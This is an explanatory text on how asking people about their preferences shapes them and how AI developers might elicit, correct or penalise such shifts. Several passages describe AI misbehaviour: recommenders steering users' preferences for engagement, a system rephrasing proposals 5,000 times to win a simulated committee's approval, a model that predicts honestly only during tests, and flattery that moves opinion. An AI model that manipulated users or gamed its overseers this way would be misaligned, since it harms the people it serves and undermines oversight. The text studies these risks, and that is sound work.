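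Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have been working out which facts they cared about. The researchers point out that a developer should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second.

The study had no control group that wasn't asked for its preferences, so it can't show how much of any change the questions caused. By the third session, several days had passed and every participant had judged 120 comparisons. In that time, participants might have read a news story about transplants, become quicker at reading the lists of facts, or grown attached to a rule because they had already used it. These influences increased together, and the data show only their combined effect. Comparing people who did three sessions with those who did five wouldn't separate these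 effects, because participants chose when to stop.

A new study could randomly assign people to three groups that all judge the same kidney scenarios on the same final day. Before then, the first group would complete four sessions about kidneys, the second would complete four sessions in the same format about something unrelated, such as rental flats, and the third would do nothing. The difference between the second and third groups would show the effect of practice with the format, and the difference between the first and second would show the effect of answering questions about kidneys. The researchers could also randomise the date of people's first answers to measure the effect of passing time.

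### Auditing raters who do distressing work

Some AI raters spend their days reading about violence, abuse or self-harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that this could gradually change which outputs these raters prefer. A rater under prolonged strain might favour replies that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, with little about people who compare chatbot replies.

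If the hypothesis is right, a simple formula gives the size of the bias. Let $p_0$ be the share of votes that the comforting reply would get from unstrained raters, $f$ the fraction of votes that come from strained raters, and $\delta$ the change in those raters' probability of choosing it. The overall share is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of votes come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, that reply's share of votes rises from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward score is then about 0.12 higher than the other reply's. These figures are hypothetical.

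Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and the correlation between teammates' votes is 0.1, their votes are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. An experiment that randomly assigned whole teams like these would need about 21 times as many people as one that assigned individuals.

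Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that would check whether raters' votes drift as they see more distressing prompts or work longer sessions. It would have to account for changes in the topics, the models and the rating instructions. Outsiders can't run this audit because companies keep individual raters' records private, so they also propose a pilot that would measure how three training stages of one openly available model respond to 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness and some neutral. The pilot could show whether their measures of comforting language work, but not whether raters' strain caused any differences in that language.

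Even a company with full records would have trouble establishing the cause, because the raters it assigns to distressing work may differ from the others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled experiments that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which they note would need ethical review. A company could avoid adding any distress by randomising when raters do distressing work they would have done anyway. Half the raters would do the distressing batch in week one and the other half in week three. All of them would judge the same test replies at the end of weeks one and two. If the groups differed after week one but not after week two, the distress would have distorted some votes without lastingly changing raters' preferences.

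## Ways of asking that limit the influence, and ways of learning without asking

A company that finds its query has changed parents' views can ask differently next time. It could ask each parent one short question and nothing more, so that her answer stays close to her baseline preference. Or it could spend an afternoon helping her work out what she wants, reasoning that she had no preference to disturb.

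### When to help people build a preference

Gregory and colleagues argued that designers of surveys about environmental damage should help respondents form their values. They wanted designers to work like architects, who build "a defensible expression of value", rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

In one experiment, people judged how many times as serious for society a death from a particular cause was as a loss of money. The loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, so the second group's multipliers should have been 100 times larger. They were almost the same. For a death caused by alcohol they were 0.91 and 0.89, and across 34 causes the two groups' answers correlated at 0.94. Asking could uncover people's fairly stable views about which deaths were worse than others, but any dollar value came from the question.

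In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) proposed a "building code", a set of guidelines that guard against common faults in how people form preferences. They argued that the code must depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design.

The household company might have either purpose. If it wants to predict how many customers will switch on message-reading when nobody has explained it to them, it should ask briefly, because a parent who has spent an afternoon on the subject no longer resembles those customers. Brief questions also suit people with a settled view. If the company must instead decide what the assistant does by default in homes with teenagers, and most parents have never thought about it, their thirty-second reactions are a poor guide, and it makes more sense to help them build a preference.

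Gregory and colleagues proposed a method with four steps. First, the analyst meets three to ten small groups of affected people and lists every attribute of the options that matters to them, while technical experts supply the facts. Second, people score each option on each attribute, usually from 0 to 100, and weight the attributes by relative importance. The analyst checks these weights for consistency. For example, someone who considers one improvement twice as good as a second, and the second four times as good as a third, should consider the first eight times as good as the third. Third, the analyst adds up the weighted scores for each option. Fourth, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see whether the result changes.

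Here is how that might look for one parent, with invented scores:

| | Weight | Reads all messages | Reads none | Reads forwarded messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable calendar | 0.4 | 90 | 50 | 75 |
| Teenager's privacy | 0.4 | 10 | 100 | 85 |
| Little effort | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **60** | **66** | **76** |

If the weight on effort stays at 0.2 and the other two weights share the remaining 0.8, forwarding comes out best whenever the weight on reliability is between 0.15 and about 0.58. A session that pushed the parent's weight on reliability from 0.4 to 0.5 would have influenced her, but the company would still build the same product.

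Gregory and colleagues admit that their method, like every method, affects people's values. They defend it by pointing out that the analyst records each step, so critics can see what people took into account. These records don't show that the result is right, since two analysts could lead similar parents to different lists of attributes and both keep perfect records. A company could test for this by having two teams work separately.

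The method also needs a skilled analyst in every session and reaches fewer than 100 people, while a survey might reach thousands. There is little evidence about how well the building code works in practice. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes initial steps towards applying it with two managers of oyster habitats. Their weights seemed free of the prominence effect, a tendency to let the most important attribute count for too much when choosing. Two managers are too few to show whether parents would do as well.

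### Touching people as little as possible

A company that wants to leave people as they are has several measures available, and each protects against something different.

Recruiting new respondents for each topic prevents views that people form while answering one query from affecting their later answers. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two large surveys, one about the metaverse and one about generative AI, in which control groups answered the same questions twice and did nothing else. The spread of their answers widened on only 2 of 71 questions in one survey and 1 of 44 in the other, and the variance typically fell by about 6%. News events are unlikely to have narrowed opinion on nearly every question, so having answered before probably played a part, although people may just have answered more carefully the second time. However, new respondents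 have no practice, and a company that needs paediatric nurses instead of parents may run out of them.

Asking each person only a few questions limits how much earlier questions can affect later answers. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator who scored texts for subjectivity noticed that several highly subjective texts in a row made them more sensitive to objectivity, so they gave the next texts lower scores. This is one person's impression, but it fits the experiments on order. Short sessions are expensive, though. Suppose the company needs 10,000 one-minute comparisons, and every rater first spends ten minutes on the instructions. With 86 comparisons per rater, it pays for about 11,200 minutes. With three per rater, it needs 3,334 raters and pays for about 43,300 minutes, nearly four times as much.

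Balanced wording reduces the response effect of a one-sided question. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the standard example from survey research, where people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising than when asked whether it should "allow" it. The company can mention both missed lessons and the teenager's privacy in one question, or give different wordings to different people. Mentioning both may give a parent two new ideas instead of one, so it can make a preference shift more likely even as it makes the answer fairer. Separate wordings avoid that problem, but each gets fewer answers, and somebody has to decide how much each wording should count.

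A "no opinion" option gives people without a view an alternative to inventing one, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that it can change survey results sharply. AI developers don't always offer it. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares an early interface for training simulated agents, where raters could answer "tie" or "can't tell", with a later one for language models, where they could only choose one of two responses. The option reduces the amount of usable data, and some raters will use it to avoid a hard question. It also can't undo the effect of reading the question. In the metaverse survey, the share of "no opinion" answers in the control group fell from 9.4% to 7.6% when people were asked again, which may mean that some had formed a view in between. In the generative AI survey, the share barely changed, from 8.3% to 8.2%.

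Finally, a query shouldn't reveal which answer the system predicts, because people may adopt it, as annotators did when GPT-4's suggested tags were on the screen. The company can hide the current model's prediction, the names of the models and other raters' votes, but it then loses any help that information would have provided. It can still tell raters the purpose of the study, and hiding that would raise separate ethical problems.

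### What random order can and cannot do

Randomising the order of questions takes almost no effort, and developers tend to rely on it. It balances order effects across people, but each person's answers are still influenced by the order they saw.

Suppose raters score assistants one after another. Let $t_j$ be the average score that assistant $j$ would get if each rater saw nothing else. Let $\bar d$ be the average effect of appearing late in the session, which is the same for every assistant, and let $\bar e_j$ be the average effect that earlier questions have on assistant $j$ in particular. With random order, its average score is

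$$\bar y_j = t_j + \bar d + \bar e_j$$

and the difference between two assistants is

$$\bar y_A - \bar y_B = (t_A - t_B) + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B)$$

If raters become stricter and take 10 points off whichever of two assistants they see second, and half of them see each assistant second, both average scores fall by 5 points and the difference between them is still correct. But every rater has scored one assistant 10 points too low. The company can use the averages to compare the assistants, but shouldn't report either average as the score parents give that assistant.

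The comparison itself is biased when an earlier question favours one option. Suppose a question about missed lessons raises the message-reading assistant's score by 10 points and leaves the other's unchanged. If half the raters see that question first, the gap between the assistants is off by 5 points, however many raters take part.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) has a small example of drift in an annotator's labels. Two annotators labelled turns of phrase in research papers, and one of them called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, the drift should have affected every type of example alike, so comparisons between types are more reliable than the overall rate.

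Randomizing the order of the questions does not reduce a preference shift caused by the questions themselves, because every rater has read all of them by the end of the session.

### Deliberation in groups

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, are the best-studied way of helping people build a view. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups and question experts with competing views, after which the organisers survey them again.

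Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has applied this to AI systems much like the household assistant. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. As the lab reports in *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if there were privacy safeguards or the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms over ones that make assumptions.

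Such discussions help people form opinions. Among the 6,342 people who deliberated in the metaverse poll that Goyal and colleagues studied, "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3%, a larger drop than in the control group. The generative AI poll had a similar result. The groups already differed somewhat before the discussions, perhaps because some people dropped out. The deliberators gave fewer "no opinion" answers than the control group in the metaverse poll and slightly more in the generative AI poll.

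Deliberation also changed how participants ranked from least to most supportive. Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank. The chance that two randomly chosen participants stay in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. On the typical metaverse question, that was about 62% for people who had deliberated and 65% for people who had only answered twice. The difference was small but appeared on 69 of 71 questions. The order changed almost as much without deliberation, which suggests that many first answers were unstable.

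A participant's final opinion may depend on who else is in the group. In a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, Goyal and colleagues scored statements in the discussions from 0 for opposition to 2 for support. When a group's average statement was half a point more supportive, the group's opinion moved about 0.8 points further toward support on a scale from 0 to 10. People who had said nothing about the topic moved about three-quarters as much. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions with examples, but not when they introduced new ideas. Nobody randomised what people said, so part of the link could come from briefing materials that changed people's minds before they spoke.

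*Preferences as fairness judgments* warns that one member with high status or good communication skills can largely determine a small group's result, and recommends checking the result against a survey of the population.

Discussion doesn't always change people's answers much. In Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues' *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (2006), fifteen people valued states of health on their own, discussed them, and could then revise their answers. Seven people made changes, revising only 3.6% of the answers in total. But *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care* describes discussion groups in which some people at first rejected any role for cost, and most later accepted that it had to play some role. Stein's participants may have been reluctant to change their answers because they had already committed to a number. If so, collecting private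 answers first would help the company limit the group's influence, but would be a drawback if it wants people to reconsider.

A conversation with a language model costs much less than a deliberative poll, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether it has similar effects on opinion. In the study, 4,088 Americans chatted with one of six models about either a set of policy proposals or, in the control group, travel. The study compared their changes of opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats about policy, and there was no such link in the control group.

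The spread of opinion, measured by standard deviation, fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.10 after the chats, although the rise was not significantly different from the control group's change. Partisan differences shrank in the polls but not after the chats. One likely reason is that a person talking to a model doesn't meet anyone who disagrees with her. However, some of the narrowing in the polls may have come from asking people twice. If answers have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 6% fall in variance among Goyal and colleagues' control groups would lower it by 0.09 points.

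Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberative polls as the standard because people can accept the process without agreeing on which way opinion ought to move. They also caution that two processes can move opinion in the same direction by very different means. For example, a model could shift parents' opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll would, but do it by flattering them.

### Changing how people answer, but not what they want

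In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and two colleagues accept that the query affects the answer and try to choose that effect, so that people answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes. Their approach falls between leaving people alone and building their preferences.

Their participants compared short routes in a driving game. Each move cost the vehicle 1 point, a coin earned 1 point and reaching the goal earned 50. Suppose one route picks up two coins while driving away from the goal, and another heads straight for the goal without collecting anything. A person might prefer the first route because it has earned more points so far, as in the *partial return* model, or the second because it shows better decisions, as in the *regret* model. Regret is the number of points a route gives up compared with the best possible play. Both models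 use the Bradley–Terry formula, but a route's score is the points it has earned in the partial return model and the negative of its regret in the regret model.

An algorithm that assumes one model while people follow the other will misread their votes. The researchers therefore randomly assigned people to different interventions and checked how well the intended model predicted their choices, compared with a control group:

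| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's points or regret | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teaching people to judge by one of them | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| The same teaching, then a different game | 10 | Significant | No effect |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Significant, small | Not significant |

The display experiment is the most striking, because nobody told participants to use the number on the screen. Showing the number isn't practical outside a game, since a developer who could calculate the right number wouldn't need raters. In the rewording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other participants answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

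A further experiment shows how hard it is to control the effect of such changes. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each route ended up. The wording did not significantly move answers towards the intended model, but significantly moved them towards the regret model instead.

When people's answers agreed more closely with a model, the algorithm usually learned better what earned points. One exception was partial return. People taught to judge by it did so, but the reward functions learned from their answers were still comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical weakness of the partial return model.

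The researchers say that their interventions change how people express preferences without altering the underlying reward function. This is nearly true by design in the game, because they had taught everyone what each object was worth. A coin was worth 1 point whichever question participants were then asked. The researchers did not test whether participants' own values had changed, and had little reason to in a driving game.

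The claim is much less secure for the question about the family's messages, where nobody has given the rater a list of points. She may take "Which assistant has better immediate outcomes?" to mean that immediate outcomes are what should count. In the teaching experiment, people kept applying the partial return standard in a new game with different rewards, which gives some reason for concern. But the new game came in the same session and its questions were worded to suit that standard, so this isn't evidence of a lasting shift.

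A proper test would randomly assign raters to one of the three wordings and, a month later, ask all of them a neutral question in a new format. If the groups' answers then agreed, the wording would have changed only how raters expressed their preferences. If raters who had been asked about immediate outcomes still cared more about those outcomes than the control group did, the wording would have changed the preferences too.

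Different wordings can be informative when developers use them openly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is a better outcome than losing but buying the ticket was a bad decision. A developer can learn both facts by asking separate groups about outcomes and decisions, but has to guess which people meant if the only question is what they "prefer".

### Inferring preferences from behaviour and surroundings

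A company can avoid the effects of asking people what they want by observing what they do instead. Some parents could already forward messages to their calendar, for example, and how often they did so is some evidence of what they want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* formalises this idea by inferring the reward function that best explains a person's observed behaviour.

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. A parent who rarely forwards messages may value privacy, or she may forget to. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of preferences and decision-making habits, and that choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem.

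A system can also learn people's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot that enters a room and finds an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. People have been walking around the vase for some time, and they would probably have broken it if they didn't care about it. The paper's algorithm works out which preferences would have made the present state likely, without watching anyone act.

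For the household assistant, a locked messaging app might play the part of the vase. Suppose half of all parents object to others reading their messages, that 60% of those parents put a separate lock on the app, and that 10% of the rest do. After finding a lock, the probability that a parent objects is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

This works best for things people have had time to arrange. It is little help in learning whether an assistant should negotiate with the dentist's assistant, because nobody's house contains any trace of a decision about that. Observation can also influence people who know about it. Players in the ultimatum game rejected more offers when they knew their responses would train an AI. And a company can't read a family's messages to find out whether the family would mind.

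### Simulated respondents

Language models can now stand in for survey respondents. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model's answers to the General Social Survey matched the participants' answers 69% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

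Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. Across 19 studies, simulations built from detailed personal data were about 75% accurate, no better than simulations given only each person's demographics. The correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers was about 0.2. A simulation can be this accurate despite the low correlation if it always guesses near the average, because its guesses will often be close but won't show how people differ. Models have improved a great deal since these studies, so a current one is probably more accurate.

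Both approaches still require asking people questions. Park and colleagues' simulations needed a two-hour interview, which is far more contact than a survey question, but the interview need not cover the topic of interest. A parent could talk about her childhood, her job and her children, and a model could then predict her view on message-reading before she had formed one. It is unclear what would make such a prediction correct when the topic is unfamiliar. If she would answer 70 after one wording and 35 after another, a perfect simulation would reproduce both numbers, and the company would still have to choose between them.

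Some people would take simulation further. A committee that reviews an AI system's proposals is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict the committee's decision and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. Skipping the meeting might even be safer, because the AI gains nothing by lobbying, flattering or misleading people whose actual opinions don't affect its feedback. The same reasoning is behind the counterfactual agent, which follows the goal someone would have written and so gains nothing by forging the written goal.

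That argument is right about the members, but the system may still control what goes into the prediction. It could try 5,000 wordings of the same proposal on the simulated committee, which wouldn't notice the repetition as a real one would, and then submit the wording that gets a yes. The protection therefore holds only if someone other than the system fixes the wording, the briefing and the date of the imagined meeting.

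Defenders of human oversight reply that people would still have to check regularly whether the AI had learned their values and was predicting them correctly, because values change and the system might drift. An AI that understood its situation might also predict honestly during tests and not afterwards. Supporters of the predicted committee can accept occasional checks, which narrows the disagreement. If a company compares one prediction in every thousand with the answers of real people who have never been asked before, the influence on the population stays very small. The checks must include new kinds of questions, since a simulation that is right about calendars can still be wrong about companions.

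### A protocol for the question about messages

Suppose the company has to decide how the assistant should treat messages in homes with teenagers. The numbers below are illustrative, and a smaller company would have to use smaller ones.

1. **Write down the decision.** The options are that the assistant reads all messages, none, or only forwarded ones. The company decides before collecting any data which results would lead to which option.

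2. **Use what is already there.** It counts missed appointments and how many parents forward messages, from records that customers have agreed to share. It doesn't read any messages.

3. **Collect first reactions.** It recruits 2,400 parents who have never taken part before and asks each of them one question. Groups of 600 get a wording that mentions missed lessons, privacy, both or neither. The order of the options is random, "no opinion" is available, and nothing on the page hints at what the company prefers. The margin of error for each group is about 4 percentage points. A randomised group that gets no question allows the company to measure any lasting shift later.

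4. **Check whether there is a view to report.** If no more than 15% choose "no opinion" and support varies by less than 10 points between wordings, the company uses these answers and stops. These limits are a matter of judgment, so it should set them in advance.

5. **Otherwise, help people to build one.** Suppose 30% have no opinion, and support among the others ranges from 41% to 68%. The company then convenes eight groups of six, made up of parents, teenagers and people who write to such families. Two teams of analysts each take four groups and don't compare notes. They list what matters, score the options, weigh the attributes and test how far the weights can move before the best option changes. Engineers answer factual questions but make no recommendation. If an AI summarises the material, members record their own judgment before seeing it.

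6. **Test the result on new people.** Another 2,000 parents choose between the three options. Half of them first read one page with the considerations that the groups raised, including those that only one team's groups mentioned. If the readers' choices differ from the groups' conclusions, a few persuasive members may have decided the outcome, or a page may be too short to replace a discussion.

7. **Keep the assistant out of the questioning.** At set-up, each family sees a fixed question that the company wrote, and the assistant can't reword it or choose when to ask it. Its training doesn't reward it for a yes. Decoupled approval can give some further protection when parents rate what it does.

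8. **Store the answers by type and ask again.** First reactions, the groups' conclusions and the choices of parents who read the page go into separate datasets, with the exact wording attached. Each year the company repeats the first survey with new parents, and it compares the results with a simulation's predictions before it lets the simulation replace any of the questions.

The protocol involves about 4,450 people, not counting the unasked group, and all but 48 of them answer a single question. If forwarding wins among both teams' groups and among the new parents, with or without the page, the company can make it the default without settling whose preferences are the real ones.

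## Correcting for a shift and choosing which preferences to follow

Even a careful protocol will cause some shifts, and a company may already hold thousands of answers collected before it had one. It could try to repair those answers by subtracting the average shift or giving unstable answers less weight. It could also model how people's preferences change, or penalise an AI system for changing them. All four corrections require some view of which preferences are the right ones, and that view can't come from the data.

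### Subtracting the average shift

Suppose parents who got the query about messages rate message-reading at 55 out of 100 a month later, and a randomly chosen group that never got it rates it at 50. The company can subtract 5 from each questioned parent's rating. The corrected average will then be right, apart from sampling error. The individual ratings will be right only if the query moved everyone by the same amount. Here are two parents for whom it didn't:

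| | Without the query | Shift | After the query | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 45 | +20 | 65 | 60 |
| Parent B | 55 | −10 | 45 | 40 |
| Average | 50 | +5 | 55 | 50 |

If the assistant reads messages whenever a parent's support is above 50, it will do the opposite of what each parent would have wanted without the query. The correction moves A's rating 5 points closer to her baseline and B's 5 points further from hers, but it doesn't change what the assistant does in either case.

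In general, if $d$ is the size of a parent's shift and $\bar d$ is the average shift, subtracting $\bar d$ reduces the mean squared error of the ratings from $\bar d^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d)$ to $\mathrm{Var}(d)$. For these two parents, the error falls from 250 to 225, so nine-tenths of it remains. A company choosing one default for all its customers may only need the average, but a company that tailors the assistant to each family needs the individual figures.

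Separate corrections for different groups would help if, say, A is typical of parents with young children and B of parents with teenagers. Correcting for a single person is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They ask whether anyone could measure such a bias in one person rather than across a sample.

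A correction measured on one question may not fit another. If the query raised support from 50% to 55%, the company could describe the effect as 5 percentage points or as 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Suppose 95% of questioned parents say yes to a different question. Subtracting 5 points gives 90%, and subtracting 0.2 from the score gives 94%. The company can't determine from the original experiment which figure is closer to the support there would have been without the query.

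### Giving unstable answers less weight

The company could also give less weight to raters who contradict themselves. Suppose 60 raters are consistent and 70% of them favour message-reading, while 40 are inconsistent and 40% of them favour it. Overall support is 58%. If the inconsistent raters' votes count half as much, support rises to 62.5%.

This is reasonable if the inconsistent votes are mostly noise. But a preference that an earlier query created can also look consistent, so the correction may give extra weight to the shift the company wants to remove. Some inconsistent raters may also be working out what they think, as some participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study may have been.

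Choosing which preferences to follow also raises a question of fairness. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that voting rules normally treat all ballots alike. They can imagine reasons to treat evaluators differently in AI development, for instance because some have more experience or have influenced one another, but they consider it an open question whether democratic norms should apply there.

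### Modelling the change and penalising it

A more ambitious correction tracks each person's preferences as they change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) developed one for systems that choose which videos or articles to show people. Such a system, if it plans ahead, can gain by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

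Their method represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as another list $x$. The item's value to the user is $u_t^{\top}x$, and she picks it with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u_t^{\top}x}$, adjusted for how common such items are among those she sees. For a choice between two equally common items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores $\beta u_t^{\top}x$.

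Nobody observes $u_t$ directly, so the researchers trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had shown people and what they had picked. The network estimates a user's next preferences, and it was trained to make estimates that predict her next pick. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers simulated a pick, added it to the user's history and repeated the process.

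They then added a penalty for changing people. The recommender's reward had three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})\big]$$

Each part scores the items the user picked. The first uses her current preferences, and the second her initial ones. The third uses the preferences she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random, which the researchers treat as an approximation of natural change. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty, and in the experiment all three parts counted equally.

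The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew:

| Items scored by | Short-sighted recommender | Recommender that plans ahead | The same with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead raised engagement (the first row) by driving users towards one small region of possible preferences. What they picked had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to where they started. Engagement fell by 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" the researchers describe.

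The penalised recommender was trained to raise this total, so the large increase shows only that the penalty worked as designed. The researchers had to assume that the total is a good measure of what people want.

In practice, a developer would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers trained both planning recommenders that way, the penalised one still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that manipulative recommender look much less harmful than it was. Real users would probably be harder to predict, since their preferences also depend on what they believe about the world.

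For the household company, the closest equivalent of random items would be randomly chosen questions. Those still influence parents, so a group that gets no questions is a better baseline. With either baseline, the penalty discourages good changes along with bad ones. If a question leads a rater to a new criterion that she would gladly keep, the system is still penalized.

### Why behaviour can't separate preference from bias

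Subtraction treats the view a parent would have had without the query as the right one. Down-weighting favours people with steady views, and the penalty favours whichever changes the designer has called safe. It would be better to learn from people's behaviour which of their answers express what they want and which come from bias, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible without further assumptions.

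They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. They assume an observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more data can't help. The observer's task is to infer $R$ from $\pi$.

Take a rater who votes for message-reading when the query mentions missed lessons and against it when the query mentions the teenager. All of these explanations fit her behaviour:

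- She wants a reliable calendar, and talk of teenagers biases her.
- She wants to protect the teenager's privacy, and talk of missed lessons biases her.
- She wants to give exactly these answers and succeeds every time.
- She wants to avoid giving these answers and fails every time.
- She wants nothing, and this is just how she behaves.

Every explanation of a person's behaviour also has a mirror image, in which she wants the opposite and her planner chooses actions that frustrate those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

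Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, favours the absurd ones here. The last three can be written as very short additions to a description of the rater's behaviour. A sensible explanation is longer because it must also specify how strongly each bias affects her on each subject. Its mirror image is about as simple as the original, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about absurd explanations and mirror images for any reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex.

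People still work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. They call these *normative assumptions*, and an AI system would need some too.

The result holds even for a randomised experiment. The experiment can show that mentioning missed lessons raises support by 20 points, but not whether the mention biased parents or reminded them of something they care about.

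Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a definition of manipulation in which a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those preferences badly. Applying this definition requires already knowing her preferences. It also has the awkward consequence that, if she makes mistakes, a system that serves her preferences perfectly would take decisions away from her.

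### When the reward function itself can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes the choice of which preferences to follow, using a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set $\Theta$ of the person's possible cognitive states, and each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The AI system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world.

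In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts as a sceptic and scores the first theory −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later theory +100. If the system stops showing them, he becomes a sceptic again.

The system's best plan depends on which Bob does the scoring. Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score that cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. The person is in state $\theta_t$ at that step, starts in $\theta_0$ and ends in $\theta_H$. Three natural choices, each added up over all the steps, are

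$$\begin{aligned}
\text{real-time reward:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)\\
\text{initial reward:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)\\
\text{final reward:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the system can either show Bob four conspiracy theories or do nothing, which scores 0. By real-time reward, the four theories are worth $-100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 200$, so the system shows them. By final reward, they are worth 400, because Bob, by then a conspiracy theorist, approves of all four. By initial reward, they are worth −400, so the system does nothing.

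Under real-time reward, a system that influences someone loses 100 in reward at first but gains from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states, where the person can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward per step is higher after influencing her than it could be without influencing her, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence her. A riggable learning process creates the same incentive.

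Final reward gives the system even more freedom, because the original Bob's objection never counts. One step is enough to make influence worthwhile. The objective is sensible in that people often judge things better in hindsight, but it relies on the judgment of whatever person the system has produced. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

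Initial reward protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he becomes a sceptic by chance, the system draws him back in, because only his initial preferences count. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, since if the system has kept his preferences the same, he will say that he wants more of the same content. Similarly, a parent who approves the reading of her daughter's messages when the girl is eight could find the assistant still following that answer when she is fourteen.

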